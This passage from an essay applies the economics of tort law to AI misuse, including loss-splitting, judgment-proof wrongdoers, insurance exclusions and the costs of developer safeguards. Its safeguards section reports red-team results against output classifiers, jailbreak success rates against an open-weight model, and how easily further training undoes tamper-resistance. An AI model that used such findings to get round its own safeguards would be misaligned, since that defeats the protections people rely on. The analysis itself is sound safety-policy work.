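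The argument extends to anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as Shavell's example of research into safety technology. A court can determine whether a service had a consent check in May 2026, but it can hardly tell whether the company spent enough on inventing a better one. A company that bears the residual loss has a reason to do that research whether or not a court examines it. Under negligence, a court can partly offset excessive activity by requiring somewhat more care than the Hand formula would. The extra care prevents some harm and makes the activity less attractive, but it would not be worth its cost if the court could control the activity directly.

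Victims can change their activity levels too. Under negligence, they bear the residual loss, and they can reduce it by exposing themselves less, as Kelley did when she wiped her social media. Whether that is a good thing depends on what they give up. Shavell observes that strict liability tends to apply to unusual activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals, that impose a real risk on people going about their lives. Answering the phone and showing photographs to friends look like ordinary life, and few people would want the law to discourage them. That favours putting the residual loss on the business, at least where substantial harm remains after everyone has taken due care. Where little harm remains, as with many everyday uses of a chatbot, it doesn't matter much who bears the loss.

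Shavell also proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both the developer and the victim to choose the right level of activity. Each would have to bear the whole residual loss, but a liability rule can only move that loss from one to the other. The state could solve this by fining the developer an amount equal to the harm and leaving the victim uncompensated. Carbonara and colleagues object that most people would find this unjust, and that a victim who could expect no money would have no reason to sue.

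### Splitting the residual loss

Since no rule can be perfect, Carbonara and colleagues ask what fraction of the residual loss the injurer should bear to get the best compromise. They split the loss only when neither party was negligent. A careless party therefore cannot use the split to pass on part of the loss, so both still have good reason to take due care.

They find that splitting the cost of an accident between the two parties is better than placing it all on one when their activities are about equally risky or about equally valuable, or when one is riskier but more valuable. If the activities are exactly equal, each party should bear half. In their example, a truck and a car collide in bad weather although both drivers were careful, and the truck's journeys are both more useful and more dangerous. Truck drivers would drive too much if they never paid for such accidents, and car drivers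 would drive too much if truck drivers always paid, so splitting the cost restrains both a little.

Whether to split the loss also depends on how the risks combine. If moderate amounts of two pollutants do less harm than a large amount of one, it helps to give both polluters a reason to hold back. But when the danger comes from mixing activities, as when cyclists and pedestrians use the same path, it may be better to put the whole loss on one group so that its members go elsewhere. Splitting the loss works best when each extra unit of activity is worth less than the one before, because both sides can then give up their least valuable activity. If both parties dislike risk, a split also insures each against bearing the whole loss.

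Each of these conditions applies only when everything else is equal, and in real cases they often conflict. Carbonara and colleagues suggest that a split may then be the practical answer, especially when a court can't measure what it would need to know.

The conditions for sharing the loss are mostly not met between a voice service and a person like Deborah Del Mastro. A service that opens thousands of extra accounts adds much more risk than a person who answers the phone a few more times, and it is hard to argue that she should answer it less. It is better for the service to bear the whole residual loss.

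A split between the voice service and the transfer firm is more plausible, although this goes beyond the paper's model of one injurer and one victim. Both businesses are useful, and both add risk as they grow. But a cloned voice and a fast transfer are more dangerous together than apart, which is a reason to put the loss on only one of the businesses. Sharing the loss can also lead the developer to expand too far. In the example with blocks of accounts, an even split would cost the developer 22.5 a block, so the developer would open the third block, which is worth 30 but costs society 50. The split is worthwhile only if it prevents a bigger waste at the transfer firm.

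### Waiting for someone else to act

The discussion so far has assumed that each party knows what the others can do and what the law expects. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies what happens when they don't. In its model, either of two parties can prevent a harm completely, so only one of them needs to act. Each knows its own cost of care but not the other's, and they cannot communicate. Whoever takes care pays for it alone, but both escape liability. The paper calls this problem the "tragedy of common safety", by analogy with an overgrazed common pasture.

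Suppose a voice service and a transfer firm can each prevent a harm of 100 by taking care, and the cost of care for each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. If neither acts, they split the loss equally, regardless of fault. The best common policy is for each to act when its cost is below 50, but each will act only when its cost is below about 33.

Take a transfer firm whose precaution costs 40. There is a two-thirds chance that the voice service will do nothing, so the precaution prevents an expected loss of 67 and is well worth having. But the firm would pay only half of that loss, about 33, so it saves money by doing nothing. The voice service reasons in the same way. The harm occurs 44 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, and the average total cost rises from 50 to about 56. (The split that Carbonara and colleagues recommend avoids this, because it applies only after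 both parties have taken due care.)

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that the parties will also take too little care if the court puts the whole loss on whichever of them turns out to have had the lower cost. This part of their argument is weaker because they multiply the chance that the other party does nothing by the chance that its cost is higher, as if the two were unrelated. In fact, a party does nothing because its cost is high. With that corrected, the two businesses in this example would act whenever their costs were below 50, as they should. There can still be too little care when one party's costs tend to be lower than the other's.

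Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that an ordinary negligence rule solves the problem if the law can tell the parties apart in advance, for instance as "developer" and "platform", and they act at about the same time. The rule fails when they act in turn. A platform that sees the developer has added no safeguard ought to step in, and a developer that expects this will leave the work to the platform, even if the developer could have done it more cheaply. Developers usually act first, since they decide how to release a model before any platform sees what people make with it.

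The first proposed remedy is a fine for failing to take a precaution, whether or not any harm follows. A developer then can't gain by leaving prevention to others, because it would still pay the fine. The fine should equal the harm the precaution is expected to prevent, given what others are doing. In the three-party example, that is 30 for the developer and 25 for the platform. A developer whose consent check would cost 40 would pay the fine instead, and that would be the right decision.

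A regulator setting such fines for AI companies would need to know roughly what a precaution costs across the industry, but not what it costs each firm. It would also have to verify that firms have taken the precaution. A consent check is fairly easy to verify, since an inspector can open an account and try to clone a colleague's voice, much as Consumer Reports' testers did. Account monitoring is harder to verify because a company can do it well or badly, and verification is harder still when the developer is abroad.

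The fines also have to replace damages, because companies that paid both would spend too much on prevention. Somebody else would therefore have to cover the victims' losses, and where victims can take care too, the model requires them to be insured. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa admit that they are describing an ideal regulator and leave aside the danger that industry will influence a real one.

The other remedy is **precaution cost liability**, which lets a party that takes care recover the cost from someone who benefited. Suppose the voice service acts first and the transfer firm can see whether the service checked consent. If it didn't, the service must refund the firm's screening costs, and the firm is liable for any harm it fails to prevent. If screening costs 15 on average, the service will install its own check whenever that costs less than 15. Otherwise it will leave the screening to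 the firm and reimburse it. The precaution is therefore taken by the party likely to do it more cheaply.

Another version covers parties who act at the same time, and in it the party with the lower cost pays either for the harm or for the other party's care. Its proof relies on the same doubtful multiplication, so the version for parties acting in turn is better supported.

The practical problem is that courts would have to decide cases in which no harm occurred. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa ask how a court could verify that a motorist who slowed down before a crossing had really prevented an accident. For AI misuse, the court would have to decide whether a blocked transfer was a scam, whether the caller had used a cloned voice and which company's model had made it. Without a watermark or the company's own records, it may be impossible to identify the company. Most of the fraud a transfer firm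 catches probably doesn't involve AI, so voice services should pay at most a small part of the screening costs.

Businesses that have a contract with each other can agree on refunds more easily. A model provider could give a discount to deployers that monitor their users. But companies that deal with each other will probably find out each other's costs anyway, so they need the rule least. For companies with no contract, a legislature could impose a levy on voice services and use it to pay part of the transfer firms' screening costs. This would spare the courts, but a service with a good consent check would pay as much as one with a tick-box, so services would have no reason to improve their checks. The levy could be lower for services with better safeguards, but then it would be very close to a fine.

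## Wrongdoers who cannot pay, and who makes up the shortfall

A court order for the criminal to pay $5,400 is worth something only if Del Mastro can find him and he has the money. That is the difficulty with making the criminal pay, which many people would prefer to fines and levies that make voice services pay for what he did.

Even a victim who learns the wrongdoer's name might have to collect from someone with no property in the United States. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, notes that this already makes judgments hard to enforce for many cyber harms. A gunman arrested at the scene can be sued, but few people own enough to pay for several deaths, and nobody could pay for an attack that shut down a city's power grid.

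Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish wrongdoers who escape capture from those who cannot pay. Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught, but not for a lack of money. Suppose a scammer who causes a $100,000 loss has a one in ten chance of being caught. If he owns $1 million, a court could restore the full deterrent by charging him ten times the loss. If he owns $20,000, he cannot cover even the original loss, so a larger award adds no deterrence. Many online scammers are probably both hard to catch and unable to pay.

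### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay damages in full or is out of the courts' reach. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how a lack of assets changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything he has either way.

Suppose a small voice service with $30,000 in assets could cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10 to 5 percent by adding a consent check. The check would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but save the owner only $1,500 (5 percent of $30,000, the most he can lose). If it costs $2,000, he won't install it under strict liability. He may also run a service that isn't worth its risks, because he bears less than a third of the expected harm.

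Negligence works somewhat better here, because an owner who takes due care owes nothing. Without the check he expects to lose $3,000 (10 percent of $30,000), so he would spend $2,000 on it. If the check cost $4,000, it would still be worth having, but he would skip it under either rule.

Poor injurers also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the owner bought full coverage, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave with the victims. Shavell notes that a contract insuring conduct that violates public policy may be void, so a scammer might not be covered even if he bought insurance.

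Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive and the police have to catch them first. Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who deals with the wrongdoer, can afford to pay and can influence what he does. The company that made his tools is an obvious candidate.

### When the manufacturer pays the difference

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a competitive market for a dangerous product in which both the manufacturer and the user can reduce the risk to outsiders. Its main example is guns.

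If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to make them alone liable. They then use the product carefully, pay extra for safety features worth the cost, and buy it only if its benefits exceed the expected harm. Because customers want safe products, manufacturers supply them without the threat of lawsuits.

Users with limited assets may not pay for safety features that are worth their price. Suppose a user has only $20 but might cause $100 of harm. A $3 safety feature cuts the chance of harm from 10 to 5 percent. It prevents $5 of expected harm, so the product should include it. But if only the user is liable, the feature reduces his expected liability by just $1 (5 percent of $20), so he won't pay $3 for it.

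Hay and Spier's solution is **residual-manufacturer liability**. The user pays for as much of the harm as his assets cover, and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the example, the user owes $20 and the manufacturer owes $80. The feature now saves the user $1 and the manufacturer $4, and the $5 total exceeds its $3 cost.

| Who is liable | Safety feature | Added to price | User's expected damages | Victims' unpaid expected loss | Total |
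|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User only | No | $0 | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| User only | Yes | $3 | $1 | $4 | $8 |
| User, then manufacturer | No | $8 | $2 | $0 | $10 |
| User, then manufacturer | Yes | $7 | $1 | $0 | $8 |

If only the user is liable, the product without the safety feature costs him $2 on top of the basic price and the safer one costs him $4, so he chooses the one that is worse for everyone else. If the manufacturer must cover the shortfall, the price includes that liability, and the safer product is cheaper, at $8 compared with $10.

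The higher price also discourages uses that aren't worth the risk. If the product costs society $10, a person who would get $5 of benefit from it buys it when it costs him $2 but not when it costs him $8. The user is still less careful than he should be, because he has only $20 at stake, but making him pay first gives him some reason to take care.

### When users differ

The solution works if all users have the same wealth and are equally dangerous, but Hay and Spier show that it can fail if users differ in either respect.

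Suppose first that users differ in wealth, with some having nothing and others able to pay the full $100. The manufacturer can't tell them apart. Users with nothing pay $8 for the product with the safety feature, of which $3 covers the feature and $5 covers the damages that the manufacturer expects to pay on their behalf. A solvent user who bought the same version would pay that $5 in the price and then face another $5 of expected damages himself.

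Manufacturers could attract solvent users with a version priced without the $5, but users with nothing would buy it too. Manufacturers could keep them out by adding so many safety features that this version also costs $8. Suppose the extra $5 of features cuts the chance of harm only from 5 to 3 percent. Solvent users will choose this version because it costs them $11 in total instead of $13, but the manufacturer will have spent $5 to prevent $2 of harm. Hay and Spier find that if most users can pay, it is better not to hold the manufacturer liable. This is less of a problem when a company knows who its customers are, as an AI provider usually does when the customer is a bank.

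Differences in how much harm buyers cause can lead to larger losses. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 buyers, 99 do no harm and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If only users are liable, everybody buys at $10. If the manufacturer is liable, the average harm of $3 brings the price to $13, a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. Only the dangerous buyer remains, and the price rises to $310. The net benefit falls from about $296 to one cent.

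The result depends on which group is more sensitive to price. If harmful users leave first when the price rises, residual-manufacturer liability is better than user-only liability. Courts could adjust damages to account for this, but they would have to know how each group responds to prices.

### When the user means to do harm

Hay and Spier say that their model also covers intentional harm. They point out that even criminals can avoid needless injuries or look for honest work. That makes some sense for an armed robber, who may want the cash without shooting anyone. But a scammer's income is his victim's loss, so he won't pay for a feature that prevents the harm and would even pay to avoid it.

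The example with the $310 price includes the dangerous buyer's $310.01 as a benefit to society. If he is a criminal, that is debatable, as Hay and Spier admit. Without his gain, selling to everyone at $10 gives the honest buyers $296 of benefit and costs victims $300, so user-only liability no longer looks better.

Honest users end up paying for the scammers. Suppose a voice service has 1,000 accounts, and ten belong to scammers who each cause $5,000 of harm and pay nothing. If the service is liable, it has to collect $50 an account. The scammers will hardly notice the charge. A narrator who would have paid only $40 extra gives up her account, which prevents no fraud. If 200 people like her leave, the charge rises to $62.50. A price increase might do more to deter someone who makes fake nudes out of curiosity.

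A safety feature also has to be much cheaper to be worthwhile when few users are dangerous. In the earlier example, every user had a 10 percent chance of causing harm. If only one user in 100 poses that risk, putting a $3 feature on all 100 accounts costs $300 and prevents $5 of expected harm. A liable company would rightly leave that feature out and monitor suspicious accounts instead.

So only the part of the model about the company's incentive still applies. The company saves money by preventing claims, whether or not the scammer wants a safer product. This works only if the company can reduce the misuse and the scammer has no equally good tool elsewhere.

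Many AI services are free, so users face no price that would discourage risky use. If a free account earns $2 from advertising but exposes the company to $3 in expected damages, the company can close it, restrict it, ask for identification or cover the loss from paying customers. Liability may reduce the number of free accounts, but the users never see what their use costs. The developer of a free open-weight model has no accounts to close, so liability can affect only how it prepares the model and whether it releases it.

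Several companies may have supplied what one criminal used. Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck, and Hay and Spier leave open whether all three suppliers should be liable. They also leave the cost of litigation out of their analysis, but conclude that suing manufacturers makes sense only when the unpaid damages are large enough to justify that cost, which might not be true of a $5,400 scam.

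### Small deployers and compulsory insurance

A two-person company that builds a voice app on somebody else's model may be no better able to pay than its users. The law could likewise make the model's developer cover the shortfall, and the developer could then require safeguards in its contract with the company. The other common proposal is to require the company to buy insurance before it can operate.

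In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, which is closer to the expected harm.

Insurance may also make him more careful, if the insurer can observe his care. Reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point would save him $100 without insurance and $500 in premiums with it. If the insurer can't observe his care, his premium stays the same whatever he does, so insurance makes him less careful. An AI insurer, like a regulator, could verify a consent check much more easily than account monitoring.

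The state could instead require a minimum level of assets, which doesn't make anyone less careful but can exclude useful businesses. In another of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, however careful people are. It is worth 5 to most people and 15 to the rest, so only the second group should engage in it. The state has to require assets of 50 to discourage the first group, but this also excludes anyone in the second group who has less. Compulsory insurance would cost 10, which discourages the first group but admits everyone in the second who can afford the premium.

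Firms may find it easier than individuals to pay insurance premiums, because they can borrow against future profits. But they can also shield their assets from liability, which is a reason not to rely on damages alone.

### Losses larger than the developer

The largest AI developers could pay for the damage from almost any single scam, but they too become judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Suppose a developer has $50 billion to lose, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone will use its model to cause $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million to the developer, because the developer can't lose more than $50 billion. Even a very rich company may therefore spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes.

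Trout proposes to treat such cases as the United States treats nuclear accidents. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and nobody else in the chain would be liable. Developers would also have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the companies that most underestimate the risks may be the most successful, and that a premium would turn an uncertain future cost into a bill they have to pay now.

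The proposal also relies on insurers to act as inspectors. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to examine plants, and some utilities belong to an industry institute that shares safety lessons. In one case, a utility did not heed the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout expects similar pressure on AI developers because insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large risks. They would then have reason to pay for safety research, since no competitor could take advantage of their work.

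*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. The companies would review one another's incidents and enforce common standards, since each would lose money from the others' carelessness. A pool with only a few members might still be too small to cover the catastrophe it was meant for.

Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Trout replies in effect that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a cap set well above what the company could pay, with insurance to match, is an improvement. That seems right, but neither the cap nor the insurance gives a developer reason to care about losses above the cap. Making the developer exclusively liable also removes the financial reason for deployers and platforms to take care, as in the three-party example.

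Weil proposes charging developers before a catastrophe happens. If a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose there are 1,000 such near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe. The court could add $1 billion each time, which a large company can pay. If there are only ten, it would have to add $100 billion each time, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that near misses must be fairly common for the plan to work.

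It could also encourage companies to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agrees that this is a danger in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would set the highest damages for small harms whose prevention would also reduce the large risk. Courts would then have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. When misuse is deliberate, the most informative near miss may be an attack that the police stop in time. If the attack injures nobody, there is no ordinary tort claim to which a court could add the damages.

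Compulsory insurance has critics too. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for AI businesses could hurt the people it should protect by making it too expensive to insure against injury. Potential victims are often also customers, who pay for the companies' insurance through prices. Shavell likewise calls the legal system an unusually costly way to compensate people, and thinks the better case for compulsory insurance is its effect on behaviour.

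### What insurers covered in 2026

These proposals need insurers to sell the cover, and in 2026 many were moving away from covering AI. Until then, ordinary business policies mostly didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI losses that nobody had priced, which insurers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims, and that insurers have little loss history to price that risk with. The same applies to misuse if a trick for getting round one model's safeguards works for every criminal who learns it.

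In January 2026, the company that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which can include invasions of privacy. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year.

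That figure doesn't show how many businesses lost cover. In July, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected this to remain unknown until policies came up for renewal. In September, most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A standard policy might never have covered a scam victim's lost savings, because they may not count as any of the three kinds of injury.

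Insurers were acting more on fear of future losses than on past claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few claims so far and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion. The gap in cover already affected small firms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no state-approved product replaced the lost cover. If a legislature made insurance compulsory while nobody sold it, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could stay in business.

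There are also limits to what the largest developers can pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance also didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the company survived.

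### The public as last bearer

When nobody else pays, the victims bear the loss. Suppose the break-in at the accountancy firm costs its clients $1 million. The attacker is abroad. The start-up that rented him the agent was careless, but it has only $100,000 and its insurance policy excludes generative AI. The developer took due care, so it owes nothing under negligence law. The clients recover at most $100,000 and bear at least $900,000 themselves, although no legislature decided that they should.

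Some of that loss spreads to people who had nothing to do with the break-in. If the clients have their own insurance, other policyholders share the cost through higher premiums. If victims of an attack need public hospitals or welfare payments, taxpayers cover part of the cost. After a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, the government would probably have to pay for relief whether or not it had promised to.

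The public is then insuring AI companies without collecting a premium. This makes risky services look cheaper than they are, and the companies will provide too much of them. Trout would have the government openly cover losses too large for private insurers, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. The government could charge developers for that cover in advance, with higher charges for riskier models, though it would have the same trouble judging the risk as a private insurer.

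For smaller losses, Shavell suggests that the state could set up a public fund or require potential victims to insure themselves. Either would have spared Del Mastro most of her loss. But a fund financed by general taxes gives the voice service and the transfer firm no reason to prevent the next scam.

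## What developers' precautions cost and achieve

A developer that wants to prevent misuse can act at several points, from choosing the training data to closing a customer's account. The benefit of each precaution is the harm it prevents minus the harm that moves elsewhere. If a voice service turns away 100 scammers and 60 of them do the same damage with a rival's product, it has prevented only 40 scammers' worth of harm. Precautions also require engineers' time and extra computing, and they can delay a product's release and block legitimate uses. Spending on engineers and computing appears in the company's accounts, but honest users bear most of the loss from blocked uses.

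### Changing what a model knows or will do

The earliest precaution is to remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search cleared more than 90 percent of the documents, and a small AI classifier judged the rest. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing that training required.

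The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. The models were small, and the researchers measured their knowledge with exam questions, so the results don't show how many attacks a filter would prevent.

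Filtering training data is suited to preventing harms that depend on rare knowledge. It would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, because a voice-cloning model is meant to copy voices. It would have done little to prevent the Florida State shooting either, since facts about firearms are widely available. A general image generator might be less able to make fake nudes if its developer left sexual images out of the training data, but it would also be less useful for some art and medical work.

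Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. They show it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, and reward it for telling the two apart. This adds almost no computing to each request, because the same model writes the refusal. The main drawback is that the model makes mistakes, such as refusing a hunter who asks about ammunition.

How well refusal works depends on how much effort the developer puts into it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The comparison covers each company's safeguards as a whole,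 so it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate program that checks the user's requests and the model's responses, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the share of conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points, in a sample of 5,000.

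The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needed much less computing. A lightweight detector first checks the model's internal activity as it writes, and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The detector can be set to flag traffic readily, because honest users flagged by mistake usually still get an answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. It used 3.5 percent as much computing as the earlier kind of filter. If that filter still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the new one would add about 0.8 percent. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had changed the older system in the meantime.

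Suppose that a million requests cost $10,000 to run, that each refusal costs an honest user $2 in lost time and work, and that every refusal is a mistake. If we also ignore the difference between conversations and requests, the two filters compare as follows.

| Filter | Extra computing | Refusals | Cost of refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2,370 | 3,800 | $7,600 | $9,970 |
| 2026 | about $80 | 500 | $1,000 | about $1,080 |

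In both rows, refusals cost more than computing. A developer that counted only its electricity and chips would miss most of the filter's cost, unless annoyed customers left.

By the Hand formula, the 2026 filter is worth having if it prevents at least $1,080 of expected harm per million requests. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter would only have to lower its probability by about one in a billion per million requests. That requirement is very low, but nobody knows how to check whether a filter meets it.

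The available evidence comes from testers Anthropic asked to break the system. Cunningham and colleagues report that the testers found one serious flaw in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four. The new filter is therefore probably stronger, but one flaw is too few to be sure.

These filters target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figures can't be applied to fraud, where the wording is often innocent. "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send money to this account?" could come from a scammer or a real daughter. A filter that caught most scam messages might have to refuse far more than 0.05 percent of requests.

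### Watching accounts and checking customers

An account's history reveals more than a single request. A company that sees one customer write 400 such messages to different mothers has good reason to close the account. But this monitoring reduces privacy, because a person or a program has to read what customers write, and a law firm may not accept that. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports on a service for businesses that is meant to reduce this loss of privacy by monitoring automatically for misuse without retaining their data.

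Anthropic's news listing *Security* describes a September 2026 report with case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted over eight months. Such case studies show that monitoring catches some malicious users, but to judge its effect, one would also need to know how many it missed and what those it caught did next.

Identity checks let a company relax its safeguards for people who need to do risky work. A security tester hired to break into a bank's systems makes much the same requests as a criminal hacker. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, with levels of identity verification for individuals, businesses and researchers, according to SQ Magazine. OpenAI still forbids approved users to steal data, spread malware or test systems without permission. Anthropic has a similar programme. In October, it combined this with its early-access scheme to form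 three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Such checks partly solve the problem of the manufacturer who can't tell safe buyers from dangerous ones. Instead of every tester being refused, most have to complete some paperwork. People with a good purpose but no institution to vouch for it, such as a student who looks for bugs in her spare time, lose out.

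A company can also restrict what customers receive from a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of some security products receive a suggested repair or an alert from the model but cannot give it instructions. They get much of the defensive benefit, and any criminals among them would get little they could misuse.

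Provenance marks, such as a hidden watermark or a label in the file, show that a model made something. They help only if someone checks for them, and they would not have helped Molly Kelley, because the man who made the images already knew they were fake. A mark that identified the tool could still show a victim whom to sue.

### Staged release and help for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on them by itself. The company gave it only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. This is staged release, in which a developer lets a few trusted users have a model first. The drawback is that everyone else has to wait. Defenders get a head start, but it lasts only until somebody else offers an equally good model. According to Fasano and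 colleagues, that happened about five months later, with GLM-5.3.

Under the scheme, the developer also paid for precautions that potential victims would otherwise have had to buy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic promised its partners $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations, whose volunteers maintain free software that businesses rely on. Other programmes followed. The largest, described in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), is for water companies, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security.

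| Programme | Date (2026) | Support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | February | $10 million in credits |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | April | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | August | $35 million in credits |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, most of it meant for use within six months |

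Giving away $1 billion of credits probably costs a company less than $1 billion, because it values the credits at the price it charges rather than at what it spends to provide them. Credits also attract customers. Neither point makes them less useful to a water company.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*.

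Fixing open-source software has gone less well. By 2 November, Anthropic's model had listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and found 94 percent to be real, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck calculates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes in the previous two months.

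The ledger probably undercounts repairs, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, which is still only about one in eight.

Finding flaws is more useful when people have time to fix them, but Glasswing mostly paid for finding them. Volunteer maintainers have to confirm each report, then write and test a repair, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses that own their code have done better. Anthropic's business customers used an ordinary Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Donations made up only about 4 percent of Glasswing's initial $104 million, and another million dollars for maintainers' time might well prevent more harm than another million for scanning.

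Scanning can even add to the maintainers' work. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's free scans for projects that ask for them. Because the company can't check every finding by hand, the maintainers do more of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports by November, accepted six as minor and not yet judged the rest, according to VulnCheck.

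Maintainers will also soon have less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. The company argues that secrecy protects users for less time because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. It promises to send a suggested repair where it can, but accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers.

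In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right about Mythos, staged release gave defenders a shorter head start than Anthropic believed, because attackers could already have used other models. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

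A software patch does not protect a twelve-person accountancy firm until someone there installs it. But an installed patch has a great advantage over a filter on an AI model, because it stops attackers from exploiting the flaw whichever model they use.

### When anyone can download the model

After an open-weight release, the developer can no longer close accounts, improve the filters or recall the copies, and whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to keep. Precautions the developer built into the model before release stay with it, but some are easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently reverse earlier methods of making models tamper-resistant. The effects of filtering the training data last longer, which makes filtering more valuable for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

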